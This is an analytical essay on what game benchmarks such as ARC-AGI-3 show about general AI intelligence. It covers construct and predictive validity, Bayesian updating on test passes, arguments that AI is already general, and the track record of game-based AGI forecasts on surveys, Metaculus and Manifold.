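*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. By this definition, a test can be valid for some claims and not for others. For example, a driving test can be good evidence that someone can drive in a city but poor evidence that they can drive a lorry over a mountain pass.

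Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks for language models with 29 expert reviewers. Nearly all had at least one weakness. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

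ARC-AGI-3 meets these standards better than most benchmarks. Its designers define intelligence precisely (as efficiency in acquiring skills), keep most of the games private, and compare models with people. It does less well on another of Bean and colleagues' recommendations, that a benchmark should measure only the intended ability. Astra's much lower scores under the standard harness mainly reflect its note-taking, which matters in many jobs but isn't what the designers set out to measure.

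The same test can also measure different things in people and in machines. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a task in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People had trouble remembering where they had looked. Without a record of their moves, they scored 0.878 out of 1 on the harder picture version. With a record, their overall score was nearly perfect. The models always had a complete record, but some still scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the pictures came with a text description, although the description added no new information.

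The human sample was only 11 people, but the people and the models made strikingly different kinds of errors. A psychologist would suspect poor working memory in a person who scored low on this task, but a model's low score may mean only that it has trouble with pictures. Scores on games are ambiguous in the same way. When a person solves a new game in few moves, we can infer a good deal about their other abilities from what we know about other people who do so. We know much less about what else a model can do when it gets the same result.

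The most useful check would measure predictive validity, or how well a score predicts later performance elsewhere. Researchers could test models of similar size and age on unseen games, then give them several weeks of unfamiliar work in fields such as accounting, teaching and laboratory planning. The sample should include some models trained on games resembling those in the test. If the game score predicted success at the work even for those models, that would directly support the inference from games to other abilities. If it predicted success only for the other models, the score would be useful only until companies started training for it.

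### What games leave out

A test also needs content validity, which means its tasks must cover all the important parts of the ability it measures. Games leave out several things that capable people do.

The first is working towards goals that nobody has set or scored. At OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A games test gives little reason to think that an agent that runs experiments well would be just as good at deciding which ones are worth running, though it might be.

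The games also don't test work that lasts for months. ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes. Someone who restores a house or writes a doctoral thesis has to remember why they made a decision months earlier and notice when the reason no longer applies. Fortune reports that even when tasks took OpenAI's agents only four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention.

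Games on a screen don't test physical skills, such as finding a leak behind a wall or lifting a patient out of bed. This omission matters most if AGI is defined by the jobs an AI can do.

Responsibility to other people is the hardest missing ability to add to a game test. Losing a life in a game harms nobody, and the player can usually start again. A childminder or a surgeon has to keep promises, admit mistakes and decide how much risk to take with someone else's safety. Some of this depends more on character than on intelligence, and an AI could understand a duty and still neglect it. But people rely on this kind of responsibility in almost every job, and an employer would learn nothing about it from game scores.

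Designers could build many of these things into a year-long game with real people who depend on the player, but that game would be so much like a job that testing the AI at the job would be simpler.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the habit of treating every success as progress towards general intelligence. In Gerrits's summary of a restatement by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the mistake is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that any advance in one brings the other closer. The argument compares this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

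Deep Blue fits the analogy of a monkey that climbs higher and higher trees but eventually runs out of them well. People hailed its win as the first step of an AI revolution, but its search hardware and chess knowledge were of little use for anything that came later.

The analogy is less convincing for language models. A monkey's climbing skill plays no part in building a rocket, whereas the model that plays ARC-AGI-3's games also writes software and answers questions about chemistry. Small early successes can also lead to much larger ones. The Wright brothers' first flight covered less than 40 metres, but aeroplanes later crossed the Atlantic. Dreyfus's point is that an early success doesn't show by itself whether the same method can reach the goal.

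Failures should be interpreted with the same caution. Gerrits concluded in February 2026 that the Zork results showed fundamental limitations in how models reflect on their own thinking. Seven months later, a newer model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. This does not refute the conclusion, because Zork is a different kind of game, but calling the limitations fundamental was a strong claim to base on one generation of models.

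### The case that AI is already general

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence before any model did well at new games. According to Johnson's account for the university, they consider increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as people do when they judge one another, rather than looking for one definitive test.

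The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, at about the level of the Turing test. The next is expert performance, including winning gold medals at academic olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because very few people reach it.

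They also argue that critics ask too much of machines. No person knows everything or can do every kind of mental work, and people have false memories much as models make things up. An AI doesn't need a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. It also doesn't need every ability found in other creatures. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they lack an octopus's ability to control eight arms independently.

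This is a good argument against treating any single weakness as decisive, including weakness at games. If Chen and colleagues are right, the models of early 2026 were generally intelligent despite being very bad at unfamiliar games, so skill at such games can't be necessary for general intelligence. But learning an unfamiliar task is a much more central human ability than controlling eight arms. A new employee who had read every textbook but could not learn how the office worked would soon lose the job. Someone who thinks of intelligence as efficient learning, as Chollet does, will see the early failures as a serious gap and the autumn scores as more important than the olympiad medals.

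*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also covers a wide range of abilities. Each of its ten domains is worth up to 10 points, and an AI needs all 100 to qualify as AGI, so a shortfall in any domain rules it out. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement of whether ARC-AGI-3 exercises each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Exercised by ARC-AGI-3? |
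|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | no |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | no |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | hardly |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | yes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | partly |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | hardly |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | hardly |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | partly |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | no |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | no |

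This profile looks very different from what a strong common factor would predict in a person. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It also improved unevenly on GPT-4, gaining six points for mathematics and none for either kind of long-term memory.

If a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games earned a model with GPT-5's profile full marks for reasoning, working memory and visual processing, its total would rise from 57 to 72. That estimate is generous, because visual processing includes making images and videos, which the games don't require.

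Both the equal weights and the requirement of 100 points are open to dispute. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories but still reason, talk and calculate normally. Chen and colleagues could fairly say that such a person has general intelligence, and that a model with the same gap does too. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their standard is a well-educated adult without such an impairment, and that someone who forgets each day's work by the next morning can't do most of what that adult does.

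Both groups test an AI's other abilities directly instead of inferring them from games. This is usually the better approach with a language model. Asking Astra to draft a contract and showing the result to a lawyer will reveal more about its drafting ability than its score on any game. A score on games is most useful for abilities that are hard to test directly, such as coping with a job that doesn't exist yet, but nobody has been able to check whether the score predicts those abilities.

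## How much a passed test should change a forecast

Anyone who treats a pass as evidence of AGI has to estimate how strong that evidence is. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which starts with the probability of a claim before the evidence (the prior) and gives its probability afterwards. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

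The rule is simplest with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). For a positive result on a medical test, the ratio is the share of ill patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a new AI system a 10 percent chance of being broadly general and a 90 percent chance of being specialised. Suppose also that a general system would pass a test on unseen games 90 percent of the time, and a specialised one 30 percent of the time. These probabilities are all illustrative.

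Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are general and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are specialised and 270 of those pass. So 90 of the 360 systems that pass are general, and a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 10 to 25 percent. The likelihood ratio is the 90 percent pass rate of general systems divided by the 30 percent pass rate of specialised ones, or 3, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9.

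The answer changes a great deal if specialised systems pass more or less often.

| How often specialised systems pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (developers have made the test a target) | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| 5% (the games are secret and varied) | 18 | 67% | 1% |

Two people can therefore agree about the system's score and its chances beforehand, yet end up at 14 and 67 percent because they disagree about how often specialised systems pass. Most disagreement about a pass is of this kind, though people's priors may differ too. Someone who started at 1 percent would reach only about 15 percent even with the strongest test in the table.

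### Why the pass rate is hard to know

Doctors can find out how often healthy people test positive, because they usually have a more reliable way to check who is healthy. AI researchers have no such check for general intelligence. They can count how often obviously narrow programs pass, but that rate goes up once developers start preparing for the test.

Announcing a test and offering prizes for it encourages that preparation and increases the number of attempts. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to that year's competition. Suppose each team had built a specialised system with one chance in a thousand of passing, and the teams worked independently. The chance that at least one passed would still be 77 percent. If one team had a general system instead, the chance would be about 98 percent. News that somebody had passed would then be very weak evidence that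 anybody had built a general system, even though a pass by one system chosen in advance would be strong evidence that it was general.

A pass can also change what people should think of the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 percent with 172 times the computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, but noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether the result showed that o3 was intelligent or that ARC-AGI-1 was a poor measure of intelligence.

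By Bayes' rule, a pass can make it more likely both that the system is general and that the test is easy for specialised systems. Suppose the forecaster considers it equally likely that specialised systems pass 5 percent or 60 percent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the system is general from 10 to 24 percent, and the probability that the test is easy from 50 to 82 percent.

This partly justifies people who lose respect for a test after a machine passes it, if they stated their doubts beforehand, preferably as a number. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, similarly recommends treating benchmark results as a matter of inference and stating assumptions about ability explicitly.

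### Systems that are broad but have gaps

In the worked example, every system is either general or specialised, which leaves out most of the models people argue about. A language model that writes software and discusses chemistry isn't specialised, but it may still lack abilities that AGI requires.

Suppose that of the 1,000 systems, 100 are general, 300 are broad with serious gaps, and 600 are specialised. Because the games are secret and varied, only 5 percent of the specialised systems pass. But 80 percent of the broad ones pass, because the games don't test the skills they lack. The systems that pass are 90 general ones, 240 broad ones and 30 specialised ones. A system that passes therefore has a 25 percent chance of being general, compared with the 67 percent that the table gives for a secret and varied test.

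The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. In this example, a pass nearly rules out a specialised system but does almost nothing to distinguish AGI from a broad system with gaps. That distinction mattered more for GPT-6 Astra, which was already known to do more than solve puzzles.

Results on other tasks can help answer this question. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on its general intelligence index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a small lead for Astra on Epoch AI's broader index, with 166 points against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. From Sol to Astra, the score on unseen games rose eightfold on the standard harness,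 while the general scores hardly changed.

A forecaster has to count the almost unchanged general scores as well as the pass. If a general system were only a third as likely as other systems to leave those scores almost unchanged, that result would have a likelihood ratio of one third. It would cancel a pass with a ratio of 3 and return the forecast to 10 percent.

### What a failure shows

In the middle row of the table, a pass multiplies the odds by 3 and a failure divides them by 7, so the failure is the stronger evidence. With secret and varied games, a pass is the stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 18 while a failure divides them by 9.5. A failure moves the odds further whenever specialised systems pass more often than general systems fail. Most well-publicised tests probably meet that condition.

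However, how much a failure should lower the forecast depends on the assumption that general systems pass 90 percent of the time, which we can't check without a known AGI. People are the only clear examples of general intelligence, and the human testers for ARC-AGI-3 finished just 42 percent of their attempts at its public games. If general systems pass 42 percent of the time and specialised systems still pass 5 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The 42 percent pass rate may be too low for general systems, because the testers had at most half an hour per game.

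The set-up can also change the result. If the pass mark had been 90 percent, Astra would have failed ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness and passed with OpenAI's adapter on the same day. A failure is strong evidence against general intelligence only if the organisers have good reason to think a general system would have passed under the same conditions.

### Why two passes may count as one

Suppose the forecast starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1:9, and a system passes two tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first pass raises the odds to 3:9, or 25 percent. If the tests are independent, the second pass raises the odds to 9:9, or 50 percent. If the second test adds nothing to the first, the probability stays at 25 percent.

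The tests are independent here if specialised systems that pass the first are no more likely than other specialised systems to pass the second. This is often false, because the same training method can enable a system to pass both. Developers who generate millions of practice puzzles for one test can often do the same for another. If specialised systems that pass the first test have a 60 percent chance of passing the second, the second ratio falls to 1.5 and the final probability is 33 percent.

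Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that evidence that looks independent may not be, because of shared data or a shared model lineage. ARC Prize's tests show a different kind of overlap. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so passing ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence that passing ARC-AGI-2 does not. But the four models listed for October and November that scored above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3 also all scored above 91 percent on ARC-AGI-2. For models like these, passing both tests is probably little more evidence than passing ARC-AGI-3 alone.

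The same problem arises within a single test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* argues that enough long conversations with different expert judges can make it as unlikely as one wishes that a machine fooled them by luck. But repetition doesn't guard against a method that succeeds for the same reason every time. Suppose each of ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A forecaster who treated the games as independent, even though they all share one format, would multiply the odds by 189 and go from 10 to 95 percent.

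Reynolds also points out that an argument with two well-supported steps may not be well supported itself, because the second step may not start from what the first one concluded. Makers of legal research software advertised that the way they had built their tools prevented made-up answers, but a later evaluation found that the tools gave such answers to more than 17 percent of queries. A forecaster could make a similar mistake with the word "general". If it means "able to learn new games" when the forecaster estimates the pass rates, a result of 67 percent is the probability that the system can learn new games, not that it can do most jobs.

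### Identifying AGI and dating it

The same test result can have very different effects on whether we judge a particular system to be AGI and on how soon we expect AGI to come.

After Astra's success, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. Chollet, the other co-founder, said progress was twice as fast as expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). These positions are consistent, because faster progress than expected is a reason to forecast AGI sooner even if it hasn't been reached yet.

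Greg Brockman's remark about an "AGI era" mixes the two questions. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets it as a historical claim that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of a period, not a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI. On that reading, Brockman could be right even if Astra falls well short of AGI.

Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published at the start of May 2026, reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Four months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness. On ARC-AGI-1, by Chollet's account, models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 percent.

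A forecaster can apply Bayes' rule here too, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose it is equally likely that AI progress is fast and AGI is 3 years away, or that it is slow and AGI is 12 years away. The average wait is then 7.5 years. Suppose also that a near-perfect score within six months of the test's launch has a 60 percent chance in the fast case and a 15 percent chance in the slow one, which makes it four times as likely if progress is fast. Seeing such a score raises the probability of the fast case to 80 percent and reduces the average wait to 4.8 years. The forecaster can make this change even if they are certain that the system that passed is not AGI.

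A result should change a forecast date only to the extent that it was surprising. Someone who had already assumed that an AI would pass the test in the autumn of 2026 learned little about timing when one did. ARC Prize had more reason to revise its views, because it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. In one run with the adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

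Even a pass by a specialised system can bring a forecast forward if it shows that a method works better than expected or that researchers are solving hard problems quickly. DQN was not AGI, but it showed that one learning method could master dozens of games. Such a pass can also push a forecast back. If a forecaster expects AGI two years after a machine passes a certain test, and a program that can only play games then passes it, the forecaster no longer has that reason to expect AGI two years later.

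### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that both questions matter much less than people think. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they deny that crossing any threshold of ability will by itself have sudden effects. They say that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for how businesses should plan or what policymakers should do.

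Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and its consequences were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither such a clear test of success nor such immediate consequences. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades too. Its effects will also depend on how much power people give it, which is separate from what it can do.

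Kapoor and Narayanan also conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect. Whether an AI meets OpenAI's economic definition depends as much on the state of the world as on the system. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients. Human-like understanding is hard to check from outside, and definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful.

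The last point fits the arithmetic well, since a benchmark that companies aim at belongs in the 60 percent row of the table. But a forecaster has good answers to some of the other points. A date can be useful even if nothing dramatic happens on it. If AI takes 20 years to spread through accountancy after it can do most of the work, someone choosing a career at 18 has good reason to care whether that ability arrives in 2028 or 2045. Even when adoption is slow, an earlier start tends to bring the effects forward.

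Kapoor and Narayanan also base much of their confidence that adoption will be slow on earlier technologies. Electricity could not write the software or redesign the procedures that a factory needed to use it, but AI may be able to do some of that work. This is a reason to give fast adoption more than a negligible probability. It doesn't show that adoption will be fast, because laws, habits and physical equipment would still take time to change.

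They concede that AI systems that improve their own successors might lead to unbounded speedups in AI methods, and that early warning of this is important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this process, since AGI could arrive long before or long after it. A forecaster can accept this and predict the process directly, for example by estimating when AI will do most of a leading company's research without help.

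The objection is strongest against treating a pass on a games test as a reason to act. The difference between a 14 percent and a 25 percent probability of AGI matters only to someone who would act differently at the two figures. A government that had decided to inspect any system with at least a 20 percent chance of being AGI would need to know which figure was right, but a hospital choosing appointment software would not.

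## How forecasters have used game-playing milestones

Forecasters have linked AGI to games for at least ten years. Some have argued that AGI must be far off because AI can't yet play a certain game. Others have asked separately when AI would master a game and when AGI would arrive. Still others have made a game one of several tests a system must pass to count as AGI. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to check how accurate the game forecasts were and how useful the games were as evidence about AGI.

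### A lower bound from Grand Theft Auto

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, reviewed what was known about when advanced AI would arrive. He defined "high-level machine intelligence" more precisely than most forecasters did. The machine had to do 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median paid worker, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

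One method he described is to list what current AI lacks and estimate the shortest time researchers would need to supply it. This gives an earliest plausible date, not a best guess. He imagined someone who considers video games a good benchmark and notices that the most general AI system of 2016 can't even beat the Atari 2600 library. This person guesses that matching people at every PlayStation 3 game will take at least another 15 years, and doesn't want to hear about AGI until a system has "beaten Grand Theft Auto V with nothing but pixel input".

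Muehlhauser said that lower bounds of this kind, which nobody seemed to base on much more than gut feeling, were part of why he confidently predicted no high-level machine intelligence within ten years. He did not adopt Grand Theft Auto V as his own test or predict when an AI would beat it. His 70 percent interval for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was roughly 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. If he split the other 30 percent evenly between earlier and later dates, he was giving it a 15 percent chance of arriving within ten years.

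The ten years ended in mid-2026, and he was right by his own definition, since no machine could then do 95 percent of occupations, many of which are physical. The imaginary games enthusiast did less well, since Agent57 beat the standard human score on the usual Atari set only four years later. The guess about the PlayStation 3 library runs until 2031, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one game from that library in September 2026, using $571 of tokens. Portal came out in 2007 and has plenty of walkthroughs, so this was not an unseen game.

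A lower bound of this kind depends on the guesses that AGI requires a particular ability and that the ability will take at least a certain number of years to achieve. The first guess is doubtful under Muehlhauser's definition, because hardly any job involves driving around a simulated city by looking at a screen. A machine could meet his standard and still lose at Grand Theft Auto. As for the second, Muehlhauser's own interval began at 10 years, and he suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years because 10 feels like the soonest respectable answer.

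### What AI researchers expected

Also in 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They asked when AI would reach human level and when it would reach each of a long list of milestones, several of them games. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 Asterisk article by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the forecasts with what had happened by then. Five of the game milestones appear below, with later results added.

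| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | not achieved by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of active players in 2019 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | mid-2024 | not achieved by 2023 |
| Beat the best Atari players without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | Agent57 beat the standard human scores in 2020 |
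| Match a novice at a randomly selected game within ten minutes | 2026 | achieved in 2026 on some turn-based puzzles, but not shown for games in general |

Alexander counted none of the five as achieved in 2023, but small changes of wording would alter some of these verdicts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions for 2023* (2023), he marked as correct his own prediction that AI would beat "a top human player" at StarCraft. The two verdicts are consistent, because a program can beat one top player without being able to beat the best, but a forecast of "StarCraft by 2020" could be right or wrong depending on which was meant. The survey's full question about Atari asked when AI would outperform professional game testers rather than the best players, and by that standard Agent57 reached the Atari milestone six years early.

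The researchers' date for human-level AI was much later than any of these. They gave a 50 percent chance that by 2061 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 35 years after they expected an AI to pick up a random game as fast as a novice. Evidently they did not think that learning games this quickly would more or less amount to human-level AI. The 35 years somewhat exaggerate the gap, because playing like a novice after ten minutes is easier than the tests in this debate, and doing every task better than people is harder than matching one capable person.

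Progress in games then barely changed the forecast date for AGI. Between 2016 and 2022, AI systems beat professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2 and passed the Atari benchmark. Yet *Forecasting AI Progress*, a late 2019 survey that also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents, put the date for a 50 percent chance of AGI at 2060, and Grace's group got 2060 again in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and got 2047, 13 years earlier. The forecast dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved by only about one year on average.

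A simple model shows why a game milestone can arrive on schedule and barely change an AGI forecast. Suppose a forecaster's date for AGI is the date of the milestone plus a lag. The two are independent, with standard deviations of about 3 years for the milestone's date and about 12 for the lag, so the total uncertainty is √(3² + 12²), or about 12.4 years. When the milestone arrives on schedule, the uncertainty falls only to 12 years, because nearly all of it was in the lag, which no game result in the survey measured.

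The wording of the AGI question affected forecasts far more than any game did. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do all human tasks, and the 50 percent date was 2047. When they asked about all human occupations instead, the date was 2116, 69 years later. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two answers can't both be right. Researchers whose AGI dates change by decades with the phrasing were probably not deriving them from milestones.

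The researchers also forecast games much more accurately than some other milestones. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The researchers had the order backwards. They expected novice-level play at random games 40 years before publishable mathematics, but the two came within about a year of each other, and only the random-games milestone is still in doubt.

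### Montezuma's Revenge and "weakly general" AI

The best-known forecast that includes a game is on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions and the site combines them. In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which someone would publicly announce a system that could do all of the following. (Anthony is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the site's founders.)

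- Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90 percent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun like "it" refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
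- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the picture and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

One unified system has to do all four. It should, for example, be able to explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress while it plays. This requirement rules out a bundle of narrow programs, the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues warned about.

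In Montezuma's Revenge, from 1984, the player guides an explorer through an underground maze of skulls, snakes and locked doors. Scoring anything takes a long sequence of correct moves, so a program that learns by trying random moves gets almost no feedback, and DQN scored zero. Aguirre had asked about this game before the 2020 question, in Anthony (2017), *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* The last estimate before that question closed in August 2018 was June 2019, which was slightly too late. In October 2018 OpenAI published a program with a built-in reward for unfamiliar sights, and it sometimes found all 24 rooms. But it needed at least about two billion frames, which is over a year of continuous play. The 100 hours in the 2020 question come to about 22 million frames.

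The median forecast has moved back and forth:

| When | Median date for "weakly general" AI | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | – |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |

The Metaculus median was as early as 18 October 2025 when someone opened the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold. By the time that day arrived, the median was again about two years away. Language models improved greatly during 2025, so it is odd that a forecast about general AI moved later.

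The most likely explanation is the structure of the question. A system must meet every condition, so the question resolves only when the last one is met. Once forecasters think that models can handle the conversation, the pronouns and the exam, the forecast depends on when a model will be able to find 24 rooms in an Atari game from 1984, and on whether anybody will run the test. A company has little to gain from showing that its best model can do this.

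One trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI in 2025 specifically because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that GPT-3 and Agent57 had met the question's conditions in spirit in 2020, and that only the Atari condition was keeping it open. That goes too far, since neither system could both play Atari and use language, and the unified-system clause exists to stop people adding up separate achievements. But the complaint had become common by February 2026, when the business professor Ethan Mollick also singled out Atari as the only condition left, according to a summary by Blockchain News.

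It may not be the only unmet condition. A language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reader could say that no leading model meets the third condition either. The Loebner competition has not taken place since 2019. The rules provide for such disputes. According to a copy from Our World in Data (2023), a demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers is enough, and Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses will decide disputed cases by majority vote. The panel would have to choose between applying the conditions literally and following their purpose. The question was still open in February 2026, six years after Aguirre posted it.

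At least one forecaster defended the Atari condition, arguing that the question would be far from AGI without it. This argument has some merit, because it was the only one of the question's four conditions that required a system to learn by acting. But the companion question on "general" AI has no game condition. It requires a longer and more adversarial Turing test, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and high scores on exam questions and programming problems. In October 2025, its median forecast was June 2033, nearly six years later than the weaker question's. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that a system could meet even these requirements without being AGI, though only seven people had traded.

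A narrower question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), asks when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. The median forecast was July 2025 in December 2024, and had moved to April 2026 by November 2025. Throughout that year, the roughly 60 participants expected the milestone to be about five to nine months away. They seem to have thought AI was nearly capable of it, and to have kept moving the date back because nobody had done it yet.

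### Markets and bets on new games

Developers could prepare an AI for Montezuma's Revenge because it is a single, famous game. Alexander's 2023 predictions came closer to a practice-free test. He gave a 25 percent chance that by the start of 2028 an off-the-shelf AI could play a random computer game as well as a mediocre human after playing against itself any number of times. He gave a 10 percent chance that it could do so without that practice. In that case, the AI would have to start about as well as a first-time human player and improve at a similar rate, though he would accept a rate ten times slower.

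Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* asks nearly the same question about 2028. The AI must succeed more than half the time across a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators, and its programmers have days, not months, to connect it to each one. In April 2026, five months before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the market stood at 47 percent, with about 550 traders.

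Much of the discussion there is about what the question means. One trader asked whether the AI has to play in real time or may think between frames, which would decide the outcome for most shooters. Another pointed out that the connecting software could include an aimbot, a program that aims for the player. Someone else asked whether the AI could pass by playing half the games on the online store Steam, since many of those may be visual novels with no real gameplay. Three AI agents that trade as a team commented that a probability of 30 to 40 percent seemed more accurate, mainly because models respond too slowly for fast games.

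So the 47 percent reflects uncertainty about both AI and the judge. Suppose a trader is 80 percent sure that an AI will manage this with pauses and 20 percent sure that it will manage in real time, and thinks the judge is equally likely to apply either version. The trader should say 50 percent, close to the market's price, even though neither forecast is near 50. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question because nothing in its games moves until the player does.

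Another market grew out of a debate in *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), in which the three compared their forecasts for when AI could automate 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch said 40. Much of their disagreement was about whether AI would learn unfamiliar things as efficiently as people do. Cotra called this the jump from the savannah to the boardroom, because the brain that evolved for hunting can also run a company.

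She therefore asked Erdil to imagine an AI trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels that could play its first shooter reasonably well after about an hour of trying things out. She asked whether seeing this in 2025 would change his mind. Erdil replied that he would probably update substantially towards her view.

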